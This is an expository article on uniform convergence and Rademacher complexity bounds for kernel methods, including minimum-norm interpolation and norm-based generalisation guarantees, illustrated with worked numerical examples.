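# Uniform convergence bounds for kernel methods, and their limits when models fit noisy data exactly

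## What are kernel methods, and what does a generalisation guarantee promise?

Kernel methods are techniques in statistics and machine learning that fit functions to data by comparing pairs of inputs. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Examples include support vector machines, smoothing splines and kernel ridge regression. The fitted functions are often flexible enough to match every training label, so a good fit to the training data is weak evidence on its own that a function will predict well on new data.

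The classical way to get stronger evidence is uniform convergence, which bounds the difference between error on the training data and error on new data for every function in a class at once. For kernel methods, the class usually contains all functions whose norm, a measure of size and roughness, stays below a limit. These bounds work well when the method keeps the norm small, but poorly when it fits noisy labels exactly.

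### Error, noise and the best possible predictor

A learning problem starts with n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each consisting of an input and a label. We usually assume that these are independent samples from an unknown probability distribution and that future examples will come from the same distribution. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, acknowledges that this is a real restriction, but nearly all of the theory depends on it.

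A loss function measures how bad it is to predict f(x) when the label is y. Regression normally uses the squared loss (f(x) − y)². Classification uses the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training error L̂(f) is the average loss of f over the n training examples. The test error L(f) is the expected loss on a new example. Nobody can compute L(f) directly, because the distribution is unknown. The generalisation gap is L(f) − L̂(f). Its sign matters because a negative gap, where the function does better on new data than on the training data, is not a concern. Some writers use the absolute value instead.

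Even a perfect learner with unlimited data makes mistakes if inputs do not determine labels. The Bayes risk is the lowest test error that any function can reach, and label noise is what keeps it above zero. In regression the standard model is y = f\*(x) + ε, where f\* is the true function and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². Under squared loss the test error then splits neatly:

L(f) = σ² + E[(f(x) − f\*(x))²].

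The Bayes risk is σ², and only f\* attains it.

Belkin describes adding noise to a clean two-class dataset by replacing the labels of a fraction q of the examples with fair coin flips. Half of the replaced labels are still correct by chance, so the lowest possible error rate rises from zero to q/2. The best classifier stays the same, but with q = 0.8 it errs on 40% of examples.

Excess risk is test error minus the Bayes risk. A method is consistent if its excess risk goes to zero as the amount of data grows. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, has zero training error but is not consistent. Suppose noise flips each label with probability 10%, so the Bayes risk is 10%. With plenty of data, the nearest neighbour has the same true label as the new input, and the prediction is wrong when exactly one of the two labels is flipped. This happens 2 × 0.1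 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so an excess risk of 8 percentage points remains however much data is added.

### Kernels and their function spaces

A kernel k(x, z) takes two inputs and returns a number. It must be symmetric, and it must be positive semi-definite: for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any coefficients c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is at least zero. The n × n table of values k(xᵢ, xⱼ) on the training inputs is the kernel matrix K. Two kernels recur throughout the literature:

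- the Gaussian kernel, k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2h²)
- the Laplace kernel, k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖ / h)

The Gaussian and Laplace kernels both equal 1 when the inputs coincide and fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart, over a distance set by the bandwidth h. The Gaussian kernel is flat at its peak, while the Laplace kernel has a sharp corner there, so at a distance of h/10 the Gaussian similarity is 0.995 and the Laplace similarity is 0.905. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) relates the two through the Matérn family of kernels, which has a smoothness parameter. Setting it to ½ gives the Laplace kernel, and the Gaussian kernel is the limit as it goes to infinity.

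Each kernel comes with its own space of functions. The building blocks are the functions k(·, x), one for each possible input x, which give the similarity of every point to x. Take all weighted sums f = Σ cᵢk(·, xᵢ), set the squared norm of such a sum to

‖f‖² = Σ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) = cᵀKc,

and add the limits of convergent sequences. The result is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, of the kernel. By the Moore–Aronszajn theorem, every positive semi-definite kernel has exactly one. The name comes from the reproducing property: the value of f at x equals the inner product of f with k(·, x).

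Epperly (2025), in *Make the Most of What You Have*, describes an RKHS on the interval from 0 to 1 whose norm measures both the size of a function and its slope. The squared norm is ∫ (f(x)² + f′(x)²) dx. A sine wave with one full cycle on the interval has a squared norm of about 20, while one of the same height with ten cycles has a squared norm of about 1,974. The one-dimensional Laplace kernel has the same norm up to constant factors. The Gaussian kernel is much more restrictive, and its space contains only infinitely differentiable functions.

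The reproducing property also ties the norm to differences between function values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(z, z) − 2k(x, z)).

If x and z are very similar, the square root is tiny, and f can take different values at the two points only if its norm is large.

### Linear regression in disguise

A kernel method is linear regression on transformed inputs, so its predictions can be non-linear in the original inputs. For any kernel k there is a feature map φ, which turns an input into a list of numbers, such that k(x, z) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(z). For example, if inputs have two coordinates and k(x, z) = (x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)², expanding the square gives the inner product of φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂) and φ(z). Using this kernel therefore amounts to linear regression on three features. The computer never has to write the features down, because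 the kernel gives their inner products directly, a shortcut known as the kernel trick.

The Gaussian and Laplace kernels need infinitely many features. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, obtain them from Mercer's theorem, which applies to continuous kernels under mild conditions and gives the expansion

k(x, z) = Σⱼ μⱼψⱼ(x)ψⱼ(z).

The ψⱼ are basis functions, orthonormal under the distribution of the inputs, and μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the kernel eigenvalues. The jth feature is √μⱼ·ψⱼ(x). The eigenvalues depend on both the kernel and the input distribution. For the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, k(x, x) = 1 everywhere, so the eigenvalues sum to 1 and must shrink towards zero. They shrink much faster for the Gaussian kernel.

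For a given coefficient, a basis function with a smaller eigenvalue adds more to the norm. If f = Σⱼ cⱼψⱼ, then ‖f‖² = Σⱼ cⱼ²/μⱼ. A coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the squared norm when the eigenvalue is 0.5, and 1,000 when it is 0.001. Basis functions with larger eigenvalues typically vary slowly, and those with smaller eigenvalues oscillate quickly, which also explains why rough functions have large norms.

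The method of random Fourier features replaces the Gaussian kernel with a finite number m of waves with random frequencies, then fits a linear regression on them. According to Belkin, as m grows without limit, the exact fit with the smallest weights approaches the exact fit that the kernel produces.

### Ridge regression and the minimum-norm interpolant

Kernel ridge regression picks the function that minimises

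(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where the penalty λ > 0 sets the price of a large norm. The search runs over an infinite-dimensional space, yet the answer has only n unknowns. This is the representer theorem, which *On Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2019) traces to Kimeldorf and Wahba: the minimiser always has the form f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs.

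To prove this, we split any candidate f into a part in the span of the functions k(·, xᵢ) and a part orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the orthogonal part is zero at every training input, so removing it leaves the training error unchanged. Removing it also reduces the norm, and therefore the penalty, so the best f has no orthogonal part. The same argument works for losses other than squared loss and for other increasing penalties on the norm.

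With the problem down to n coefficients, setting a gradient to zero gives α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y, where y is the vector of training labels and I the identity matrix. Now let λ go to zero. The coefficients tend to

α = K⁻¹y,

and the fitted values on the training inputs are Kα = y, an exact fit. A function that fits every training label exactly is an interpolator. The RKHS of a Gaussian or Laplace kernel contains infinitely many interpolators for any dataset with distinct inputs, and this one has the smallest norm among them, by the same splitting argument. Its name is the minimum-norm interpolant, or "ridgeless" regression, and its squared norm is

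‖f‖² = αᵀKα = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Gaussian and Laplace kernel matrices are always invertible when the inputs are distinct. When a kernel matrix is singular, Epperly's general version replaces the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest-norm function among those that fit the labels as closely as possible. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) found in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* that interpolating kernel machines often predict well, although setting λ to zero on noisy data was long thought unwise.

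### Two points

An example with two training inputs shows how labels determine the norm. Suppose each input has similarity 1 with itself and 0.5 with the other, so K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. For a Gaussian kernel, the inputs are then about 1.18h apart. The inverse is K⁻¹ = (4/3)·[[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 1]].

If both labels are 1, the coefficients are (2/3, 2/3) and the squared norm is 4/3. If the labels are 1 and −1, the coefficients are (2, −2) and the squared norm is 4. The labels have the same size in both cases, but disagreement costs three times as much. In general, for similarity s, labels (1, 1) cost 2/(1 + s) and labels (1, −1) cost 2/(1 − s):

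| Similarity s | Squared norm, labels (1, 1) | Squared norm, labels (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1.005 | 200 |

As two inputs approach each other, the smallest squared norm that fits both labels falls to 1 if the labels agree and grows without limit if they disagree. At a distance of h/10, fitting opposite labels requires a squared norm of about 21 with the Laplace kernel and about 401 with the Gaussian. Label noise can give close inputs opposite labels, and more data means more pairs of close inputs.

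With a positive λ, ridge regression shrinks the fitted values towards zero, and it shrinks them more when the two labels disagree. With λ = 0.25, the labels (1, 1) give fitted values of 0.75 at both points, while the labels (1, −1) give 0.5 and −0.5.

### Why gradient descent finds the same function

Inverting K takes a lot of computation for large datasets, so practitioners often run gradient descent on the training error instead, with no norm penalty. If it starts from the zero function and uses a suitable step size, gradient descent still converges to the minimum-norm interpolant. Each step changes f by a weighted sum of the functions k(·, xᵢ), with weights proportional to the current errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Since the zero function lies in the span of the k(·, xᵢ), every later iterate does too. The training error goes to zero, so the iterates converge to the only interpolant in that span, which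 has coefficients K⁻¹y.

If the initial function has a component outside the span, gradient descent never changes that component and so, as Belkin and colleagues note, cannot reach the minimum-norm solution.

Gradient descent also fits patterns faster when a function of small norm can fit them. In the two-point example with step size 0.5, each step multiplies the remaining error by 0.25 for the labels (1, 1) and by 0.75 for the labels (1, −1). After five steps, about 0.1% of the error remains when the labels agree and 24% when they disagree. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a ridge penalty.

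### Why training error is not enough

The training error of a function chosen before seeing the data is an unbiased estimate of its test error. It is an average of n independent losses, so by the law of large numbers it is close to its expectation for large n, with a typical deviation of order 1/√n. This argument doesn't apply to a fitted function, because the choice of function depends on the data. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, explain that minimising training error selects functions that happen to do well on this particular sample, so the selected function's training error is biased downwards as an estimate of its test error.

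Choosing from a modest list is enough to cause the problem. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each assign one of two labels to every input by coin flip, and are scored on 20 training examples. Each has a test error of 50%, but the probability that at least one gets 17 or more examples right is about 72%. That classifier's training error is at most 15%, which underestimates its test error by at least 35 percentage points.

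The minimum-norm interpolant is an extreme case because its training error is zero for every possible set of labels. It is zero even when the labels are coin flips, which no classifier can predict with better than 50% accuracy on new data. We therefore can't infer anything about the interpolant's test error from its training error.

### Bounds over a whole class

One way around the selection problem is to bound the gap for all the candidates together. Let F be a class of functions fixed in advance. Two-sided uniform convergence means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data,

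|L(f) − L̂(f)| ≤ ε for every f in F.

One-sided uniform convergence drops the absolute value and requires only L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ ε for every f in F.

The position of "for every f" in these definitions matters. The law of large numbers allows each function its own small set of misleading samples. These sets differ between functions, so a sample can be representative for most of the class but badly misleading about the function that gets picked. Under uniform convergence, a typical sample is representative for all functions in F simultaneously, so the guarantee holds however the learning algorithm chose its function and however much that choice depended on the data. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which one sample size must suffice for every distribution. Bounds for kernel methods often depend on the distribution,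 for instance through the kernel eigenvalues.

Uniformity has a price, and for a finite class the price is easy to compute. For 0–1 loss, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one function's gap exceeds ε in either direction to 2·exp(−2nε²), and adding up these chances over M functions gives

ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n).

With n = 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043 for a single function, 0.073 for a thousand functions and 0.094 for a million. For the 1,000 coin-flipping classifiers and their 20 examples, ε is 0.51. This last bound is correct, even for the misleading winner, but useless because it allows a test error above 50%.

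If f̂ minimises training error over F and g is the best function in F, a two-sided bound gives more than a certificate for f̂:

L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + ε ≤ L̂(g) + ε ≤ L(g) + 2ε.

So f̂ predicts nearly as well as any function in the class. The first inequality is the hard part, and it follows from a one-sided bound. The middle one holds because f̂ has the lowest training error, and the last one involves only the fixed function g, so the ordinary law of large numbers suffices. A two-sided bound therefore adds little here, and it can require a larger ε. The class may contain functions that do badly on the training data but well on new data. These don't harm learning, but a two-sided ε has to be large enough to cover them.

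Neither kind of bound guarantees a low excess risk, because the risk of g may be well above the Bayes risk. The excess risk of f̂ is the sum of an estimation error, L(f̂) − L(g), and an approximation error, L(g) minus the Bayes risk. A larger class lowers the approximation error but raises ε.

For kernel methods, the natural classes are norm balls, the sets of all functions in the RKHS with ‖f‖ ≤ B. The norm of the fitted function is not known before the data arrive, so the usual approach is to fix a sequence of balls of growing radius, divide the failure probability δ among them, and apply the bound for the smallest ball that contains the fitted function. The result is a norm-based bound, which depends on the fitted function through its norm. A ball contains infinitely many functions, so the counting argument no longer works. The bound instead uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how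 well the functions in the ball can match random plus and minus signs attached to the data.

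## How does uniform convergence bound the test error of a kernel method?

The standard bound on a kernel method's test error is the training error plus two terms. The first is a complexity term that grows with the norm limit B and shrinks as 1/√n, and the second is a confidence term that accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. The proof bounds the largest gap between test and training error over all functions with norm at most B. It uses the kernel only at the end, to compute how well these functions can match random signs.

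### From counting labellings to matching random signs

Uniform convergence for infinite classes goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who published their key paper in English in 1971. They observed that an infinite class of two-way classifiers can produce at most 2ⁿ different labellings of n inputs, and often far fewer, so a counting argument can still work. Their measure of a class, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) cites a later refinement that bounds the gap by a constant times √(d/n) for a class of VC dimension d.

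A bound based on VC dimension doesn't help with a Gaussian kernel. Suppose we classify an input by the sign of f(x). For any finite set of distinct inputs and any labelling of them, the RKHS contains a function that fits the labels exactly, so the VC dimension is infinite. Limiting the norm doesn't change this, because we can scale any function down until its norm is within the limit without changing its sign anywhere. A useful measure of complexity has to depend on the size of the function values as well as their signs.

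Rademacher complexity does. Draw signs s₁, …, sₙ independently, each +1 or −1 with probability ½. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F on the training inputs is

R̂(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢf(xᵢ) ],

where the expectation is over the signs and "sup" is the supremum, the largest value or the limit that the values approach. For each draw of signs we pick the function that matches them best, and then we average over draws. A single function scores zero, since its values agree and disagree with random signs equally often. A class of ±1-valued functions that can produce every pattern of signs scores 1. Halving every function in a class halves its complexity, which is the sensitivity to scale that the VC dimension lacks.

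Definitions vary by constants. Bartlett and Mendelson put an absolute value around the sum and multiply by 2/n. The version above comes from Sutherland's (2024) lecture notes, *CPSC 532D — Statistical Learning Theory*, and gives slightly cleaner bounds.

### The largest gap stays close to its average

Take a loss with values between 0 and b, and let G be the largest gap in the ball:

G = sup over ‖f‖ ≤ B of (L(f) − L̂(f)).

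G is random because it depends on the training sample. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that G is far above its mean. The inequality applies to any function of n independent variables whose value changes by at most cᵢ when only the ith variable changes. Such a function exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/Σcᵢ²).

Replacing one training example changes the training error of every f by at most b/n, so it changes G by at most b/n as well. Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

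G ≤ E[G] + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With b = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.012. It is the same for any class of functions, including balls of radius 1 and 1,000. The argument relies on independent examples and a bounded loss but on no property of the kernel space, so the size of the class affects the bound only through E[G].

### Random signs replace the unknown distribution

E[G] still contains the unknown test error L(f). The standard trick is to imagine a second sample of n fresh examples, often called a ghost sample. Let L̂′(f) be the average loss of f on it. The expected value of L̂′(f) is L(f), and therefore

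E[G] ≤ E [ sup over f of (L̂′(f) − L̂(f)) ].

The inequality holds because the right-hand side lets us choose f after seeing the ghost sample, which can only make the difference larger.

Now pair the ith training example with the ith ghost example. Both come from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the expectation unchanged, but it reverses the sign of their contribution to L̂′(f) − L̂(f). We can therefore toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap. Writing ℓᵢ(f) and ℓ′ᵢ(f) for the losses of f on the two examples in the pair, the right-hand side equals

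E [ sup over f of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(ℓ′ᵢ(f) − ℓᵢ(f)) ] ≤ 2·E[R̂(ℓ∘F)],

where ℓ∘F is the class of functions that map an example to the loss of some f on it. The inequality comes from maximising over f separately for the ghost sample and for the training sample. Each maximum contributes one Rademacher complexity, hence the factor of 2.

This step, called symmetrisation, removes the ghost sample, so the bound now depends on the functions only through their losses on n examples. It again assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Bartlett and Mendelson point out that proofs in the Vapnik–Chervonenkis style begin in nearly the same way.

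The factor of 2 may be an artefact of the method. In *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari compared their bounds for linear predictors with guarantees for online algorithms, which receive examples one at a time and update after each. The two matched except for a factor of 2, which they attributed essentially to symmetrisation.

### Contraction removes the loss

The complexity on the right is that of the losses, while the norm controls the functions themselves. To get from one to the other we assume that the loss is Lipschitz in the prediction: for some constant ρ and any predictions u and v,

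|ℓ(u, y) − ℓ(v, y)| ≤ ρ|u − v|.

The absolute loss |f(x) − y| has ρ = 1, and so does the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) for labels ±1. The contraction lemma then gives

R̂(ℓ∘F) ≤ ρ·R̂(F).

The proof replaces the losses by predictions one example at a time. Fix the signs s₂, …, sₙ and let A(f) be the signed sum of the losses on examples 2 to n. Averaging over the two values of s₁ gives

½ · sup over f and g of [ℓ₁(f) − ℓ₁(g) + A(f) + A(g)],

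where f is the best choice when s₁ = +1 and g the best choice when s₁ = −1. The difference ℓ₁(f) − ℓ₁(g) is at most ρ|f(x₁) − g(x₁)|. Swapping f and g leaves A(f) + A(g) unchanged, so we can always order the pair to make f(x₁) − g(x₁) non-negative and drop the absolute value. What is left is the same average as before with ρf(x₁) in place of the loss on the first example. Repeating this for the other n − 1 examples finishes the proof.

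Bartlett and Mendelson credit the lemma to Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand's 1991 book on probability in Banach spaces. Their version has an extra factor of 2 because their definition takes an absolute value. The lemma holds for any class of real-valued functions, so up to this point F could be a set of decision trees.

### The complexity of a norm ball

The remaining task is to compute R̂ for the ball of radius B. By the reproducing property, f(xᵢ) is the inner product of f with k(·, xᵢ), so

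Σᵢ sᵢf(xᵢ) = ⟨f, Σᵢ sᵢk(·, xᵢ)⟩.

The signs and the inputs now sit together in a single element of the RKHS. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest inner product between this element and a function of norm at most B is B times the element's norm. The function that attains it points in the same direction. The squared norm of the element is

Σᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) = sᵀKs.

If i and j differ, sᵢsⱼ averages to zero. If they are equal, sᵢsⱼ is always 1. The average of sᵀKs over all draws is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries k(xᵢ, xᵢ), which is the trace of K. We need the average of the square root, and Jensen's inequality guarantees that this is at most the square root of the average. Dividing by n,

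R̂ ≤ B√(Tr K) / n.

Jensen's inequality is the only step that makes the formula inexact, and the error is small. In the two-point example from the previous section, where the inputs have similarity 0.5, sᵀKs is 3 when the signs agree and 1 when they differ. The average square root is (1.732 + 1)/2 = 1.366, compared with √(Tr K) = 1.414. For any kernel matrix, the Khintchine–Kahane inequality, a general result on random signs, guarantees that the formula overestimates the ball's Rademacher complexity by at most a factor of √2.

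The calculation depends on the reproducing property, which ensures that a function of small RKHS norm can't have a large value at any x where k(x, x) is moderate. If we instead measured functions by their root-mean-square value, √E[f(x)²], and the input distribution were continuous, a function could have tall, narrow spikes at all the training inputs and still have a tiny norm. It could then match any signs perfectly, and the complexity of the ball would be infinite.

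### Why the number of features never appears

k(x, x) is the squared length of the feature vector φ(x). The bound depends on the lengths of the feature vectors and the norm limit, but not on the number of features. A single feature that always equals 1 gives k(x, x) = 1, and so do a thousand features that each equal 1/√1000. Random Fourier features can use a sine and a cosine for each wave, scaled so that k(x, x) = 1. For a given norm limit, the bound is then the same for a hundred waves, a million waves, and the Gaussian kernel they approximate.

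An older way to prove such bounds is to cover the set of weight vectors with small balls and count the balls. Sutherland derives both a covering bound and a Rademacher complexity bound for logistic regression with d features and n examples. The covering bound contains a term of order √(d ln n), so it is infinite when there are infinitely many features. With 1,000 features and 10,000 examples, it is more than ten times as large as the Rademacher bound.

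The number of features, d, is absent from the bound because of how we measure the size of the weights. If we limit the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares, the best match to the signs puts all its weight on the feature that correlates best with them, and more features give more chances of a lucky correlation. Kakade and colleagues obtain a complexity of at most W√(2 ln(2d)/n) in this case, where W is the limit on the sum of the absolute weights and every feature lies between −1 and 1. This bound does depend on d, but only through a logarithm.

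Averaging over the inputs gives another view. Bartlett and Mendelson note that the expected value of k(x, x) equals the sum of the kernel eigenvalues, so the expected complexity is at most

B√((μ₁ + μ₂ + …) / n).

The bound depends on the kernel's eigenvalues only through their sum. A kernel whose only nonzero eigenvalue is 1 gets the same bound as a Gaussian kernel with infinitely many eigenvalues that add up to 1, although learning a single coefficient is easier. More refined arguments, such as those of Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, use the decay of the eigenvalues to get faster rates.

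### The final inequality

Putting the pieces together bounds the gap in terms of the expected value of R̂. To use the kernel matrix we actually have, we apply McDiarmid's inequality a second time, to R̂(ℓ∘F), which also moves by at most b/n when one example changes. Splitting δ between the two applications gives the final result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f with ‖f‖ ≤ B satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2ρB√(Tr K)/n + 3b√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

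The 3 is the sum of one deviation for G and two for R̂, because the bound multiplies R̂ by 2. Every term on the right-hand side is known once we have the data.

As an example, take a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, such as the Gaussian, and let B = 10 and n = 10,000. Let the loss be 1-Lipschitz with values in [0, 1], for instance the absolute error capped at 1, and ask for 95% confidence. The trace of K is 10,000 and its square root is 100. The complexity term is

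2 × 10 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.2,

and the confidence term is 3 × √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.04. A function in the ball with a training error of 0.05 therefore has a test error of at most about 0.29. Here the trace is the same for every sample, so the second use of McDiarmid's inequality is unnecessary and the confidence term could be 0.012. The complexity term would still be 0.2, and for most purposes it is the one that matters.

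When k(x, x) = 1 and ρ = 1, the complexity term is simply 2B/√n:

| Norm limit B | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.1 |

Halving the term takes four times as much data. For a loss in [0, 1], the bound guarantees nothing once B reaches √n/2, so a norm of 50 is too large for 10,000 examples but acceptable for a million.

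### When the norm is not known in advance

The bound holds only for a ball whose radius B we fix before seeing the data, so if the fitted function has norm 9.3, we can't set B = 9.3 afterwards.

The previous section described the remedy, a sequence of growing balls that share the failure probability. Take the balls of radius 1, 2, 3, … and allow the ball of radius j a failure probability of δ/(j(j + 1)). These shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bounds for all the balls hold together. The smallest ball that contains f has radius at most ‖f‖ + 1, so every f in the RKHS satisfies

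L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2ρ(‖f‖ + 1)√(Tr K)/n + 3b√(ln(2(‖f‖ + 1)(‖f‖ + 2)/δ) / 2n).

Not knowing the norm beforehand loosens the bound only slightly. For the function of norm 9.3 we use the ball of radius 10, whose share of δ = 0.05 is 0.05/110, or about 0.00045. The confidence term rises from 0.041 to 0.061 and the complexity term stays at 0.2, so the bound increases by 0.02. For larger norms, the confidence term grows only as the square root of the norm's logarithm.

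Sterkenburg and colleagues present a version that divides δ equally among a finite number of classes, which is simpler but requires a largest class. With an infinite sequence of classes, the shares have to shrink. Doubling the radius at each step (1, 2, 4, …) reduces the logarithmic term further, but the radius used in the bound may then be almost twice the norm.

### Why penalise the norm?

We can use the norm-based bound as a learning rule by choosing the f that minimises its right-hand side, which is training error plus a penalty that increases with ‖f‖. This is structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik proposed as a general principle for learning from a sequence of increasingly complex classes. Sterkenburg and colleagues interpret it as a form of Occam's razor, in which a learner with a rich class must trade fit for simplicity.

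Suppose three candidate functions have the training errors below, with k(x, x) = 1 and ρ = 1 as before. For simplicity, the bounds omit the confidence term and use each function's exact norm.

| Norm | Training error | Bound, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.254 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

The rule selects the smoothest function with 10,000 examples, even though that function fits the data worst, and the roughest with a million. It therefore allows more complex functions as the data grow, without anyone having to specify how quickly complexity should increase.

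It also comes with a guarantee. Write pen(f) for everything the norm-based bound adds to the training error, and let f̂ be the function that the rule picks. For any fixed function g in the RKHS,

L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + pen(f̂) ≤ L̂(g) + pen(g) ≤ L(g) + pen(g) + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. So f̂ does nearly as well as any function whose penalty is small, without our knowing which function that is or how large its norm is. For a fixed g and a kernel with bounded k(x, x), pen(g) goes to zero as n grows. The test error of f̂ therefore ends up no higher than the lowest test error in the whole RKHS, even though no single ball contains every function in it.

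Kernel ridge regression isn't exactly this rule, since it penalises λ‖f‖² and the bound's main term is proportional to ‖f‖. But on a given dataset, the ridge solution for a particular λ also has the lowest training error among all functions whose norm is no larger than its own. If another function in that ball had lower training error, its penalised error would be lower too, so the ridge solution would not be the minimiser. Changing λ therefore moves the solution through a sequence of balls, as changing B does.

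A positive λ also limits the norm before any data arrive. The zero function has a penalised error equal to the mean squared label, and the ridge solution can't do worse, so

‖f̂‖² ≤ (1/λ) · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ².

If the labels lie between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.01, the ridge solution has norm at most 10. It therefore always lies in the ball from the worked example, so we don't need a union bound over balls.

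This argument supports penalising the norm, but it is a poor guide to how large the penalty should be. The right-hand side is an often loose upper bound on the test error, and minimising it tends to penalise the norm too heavily. In practice, people usually choose λ by measuring the error on held-out data.

### Losses that are not Lipschitz

Both of the most familiar losses break the contraction step. The 0–1 loss jumps when f(x) changes sign, so an arbitrarily small change in the prediction can change the loss by 1. The usual remedy is a ramp. The margin of f on an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the sign is right. The ramp loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin rises to some γ > 0, and stays there. It is never below the 0–1 loss and its slope is at most 1/γ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every f in the ball has an error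 rate of at most

(average ramp loss on the training data) + 2B√(Tr K)/(γn) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

Doubling f doubles its norm and its margins but leaves the classifier unchanged. The bound also stays the same, because it depends on B and γ only through their ratio B/γ. It is smaller when the margin is large relative to the norm, which the VC dimension does not take into account.

Bartlett and Mendelson proved a theorem of this form for kernel methods in 2002, with larger constants. In the worked example with γ = 1, their two extra terms are 0.40 and 0.13, compared with 0.20 and 0.04 here. Kakade and colleagues give a version that holds for all margins γ at once, using the same union bound over a sequence. With 10,000 examples, γ = 1 and predictions that reach 10, this adds only 0.013 to the bound.

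The slope of the squared loss (f(x) − y)² has magnitude 2|f(x) − y|, which is unbounded if predictions or labels are unbounded. Restricting the norm of f to at most B bounds the predictions, because the reproducing property gives |f(x)| ≤ B√k(x, x). If k(x, x) = 1 and labels lie between −Y and Y, squared loss on this ball is Lipschitz with constant ρ = 2(B + Y) and is at most b = (B + Y)².

The bound then holds, but its constants are large. In the worked example with Y = 1, ρ is 22 and b is 121, so the complexity term grows from 0.2 to 4.4 and the confidence term from 0.04 to 4.9. The bound is too large to be useful, since predicting zero everywhere has a squared error of at most 1. Getting the complexity term back down to 0.2 would take about 4.8 million examples. The bound now grows roughly as B², because the norm affects both the size of the ball and the slope of the loss.

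Clipping the predictions avoids much of this. If all labels lie between −1 and 1, we can replace any prediction outside that range with the nearer endpoint, which never increases the squared error. The loss of the clipped prediction has ρ = 4 and b = 4 whatever the norm, and the two terms fall to 0.8 and 0.16. The guarantee then applies to the clipped predictor rather than to f.

Clipping in this form requires a known limit on the labels, but labels are unbounded under the standard regression model with Gaussian noise. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, examine a workaround that takes limits Tₙ on the labels and Qₙ on the predictions that hold with high probability, and treats squared loss as Lipschitz with constant 2(Qₙ + Tₙ). Both limits grow indefinitely with n, because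 a larger sample is more likely to contain an extreme value. They grow slowly. The largest of 10,000 standard Gaussian draws is typically about 3.9, and the largest of a million about 4.9. If B is fixed, the factor 1/√n more than offsets this growth, but it doesn't if the norm of the fitted function grows like √n.

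## When are these bounds useful?

The basic bound is informative when the norm of the fitted function is small compared with √n. Regularised regression, support vector machines and exact fits to noiseless labels can all meet this condition. For the first two, refinements of the bound come close to the best guarantee that any method could have.

### Looking only near the best function

The basic bound can't show that excess risk falls faster than 1/√n. This is usually pessimistic for squared loss, because the bound covers every function in the ball, including many that fit too badly for any sensible algorithm to pick. *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005) gets faster rates by considering only functions close to the best one.

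Suppose the true function f\* lies in the ball, and compare its squared loss with that of another function f on the same examples. The expected difference is the excess risk of f, written r. If predictions and labels are bounded, the variance of the difference is at most a constant times r, because a function with nearly the same test error as f\* must also make nearly the same predictions. The average difference over n examples therefore fluctuates by about √(r/n). For f to have lower training error than f\*, the fluctuation must be at least r, which is likely only if r is of order 1/n or smaller. When f is the only alternative to f\*, the excess risk is therefore of order 1/n rather than 1/√n.

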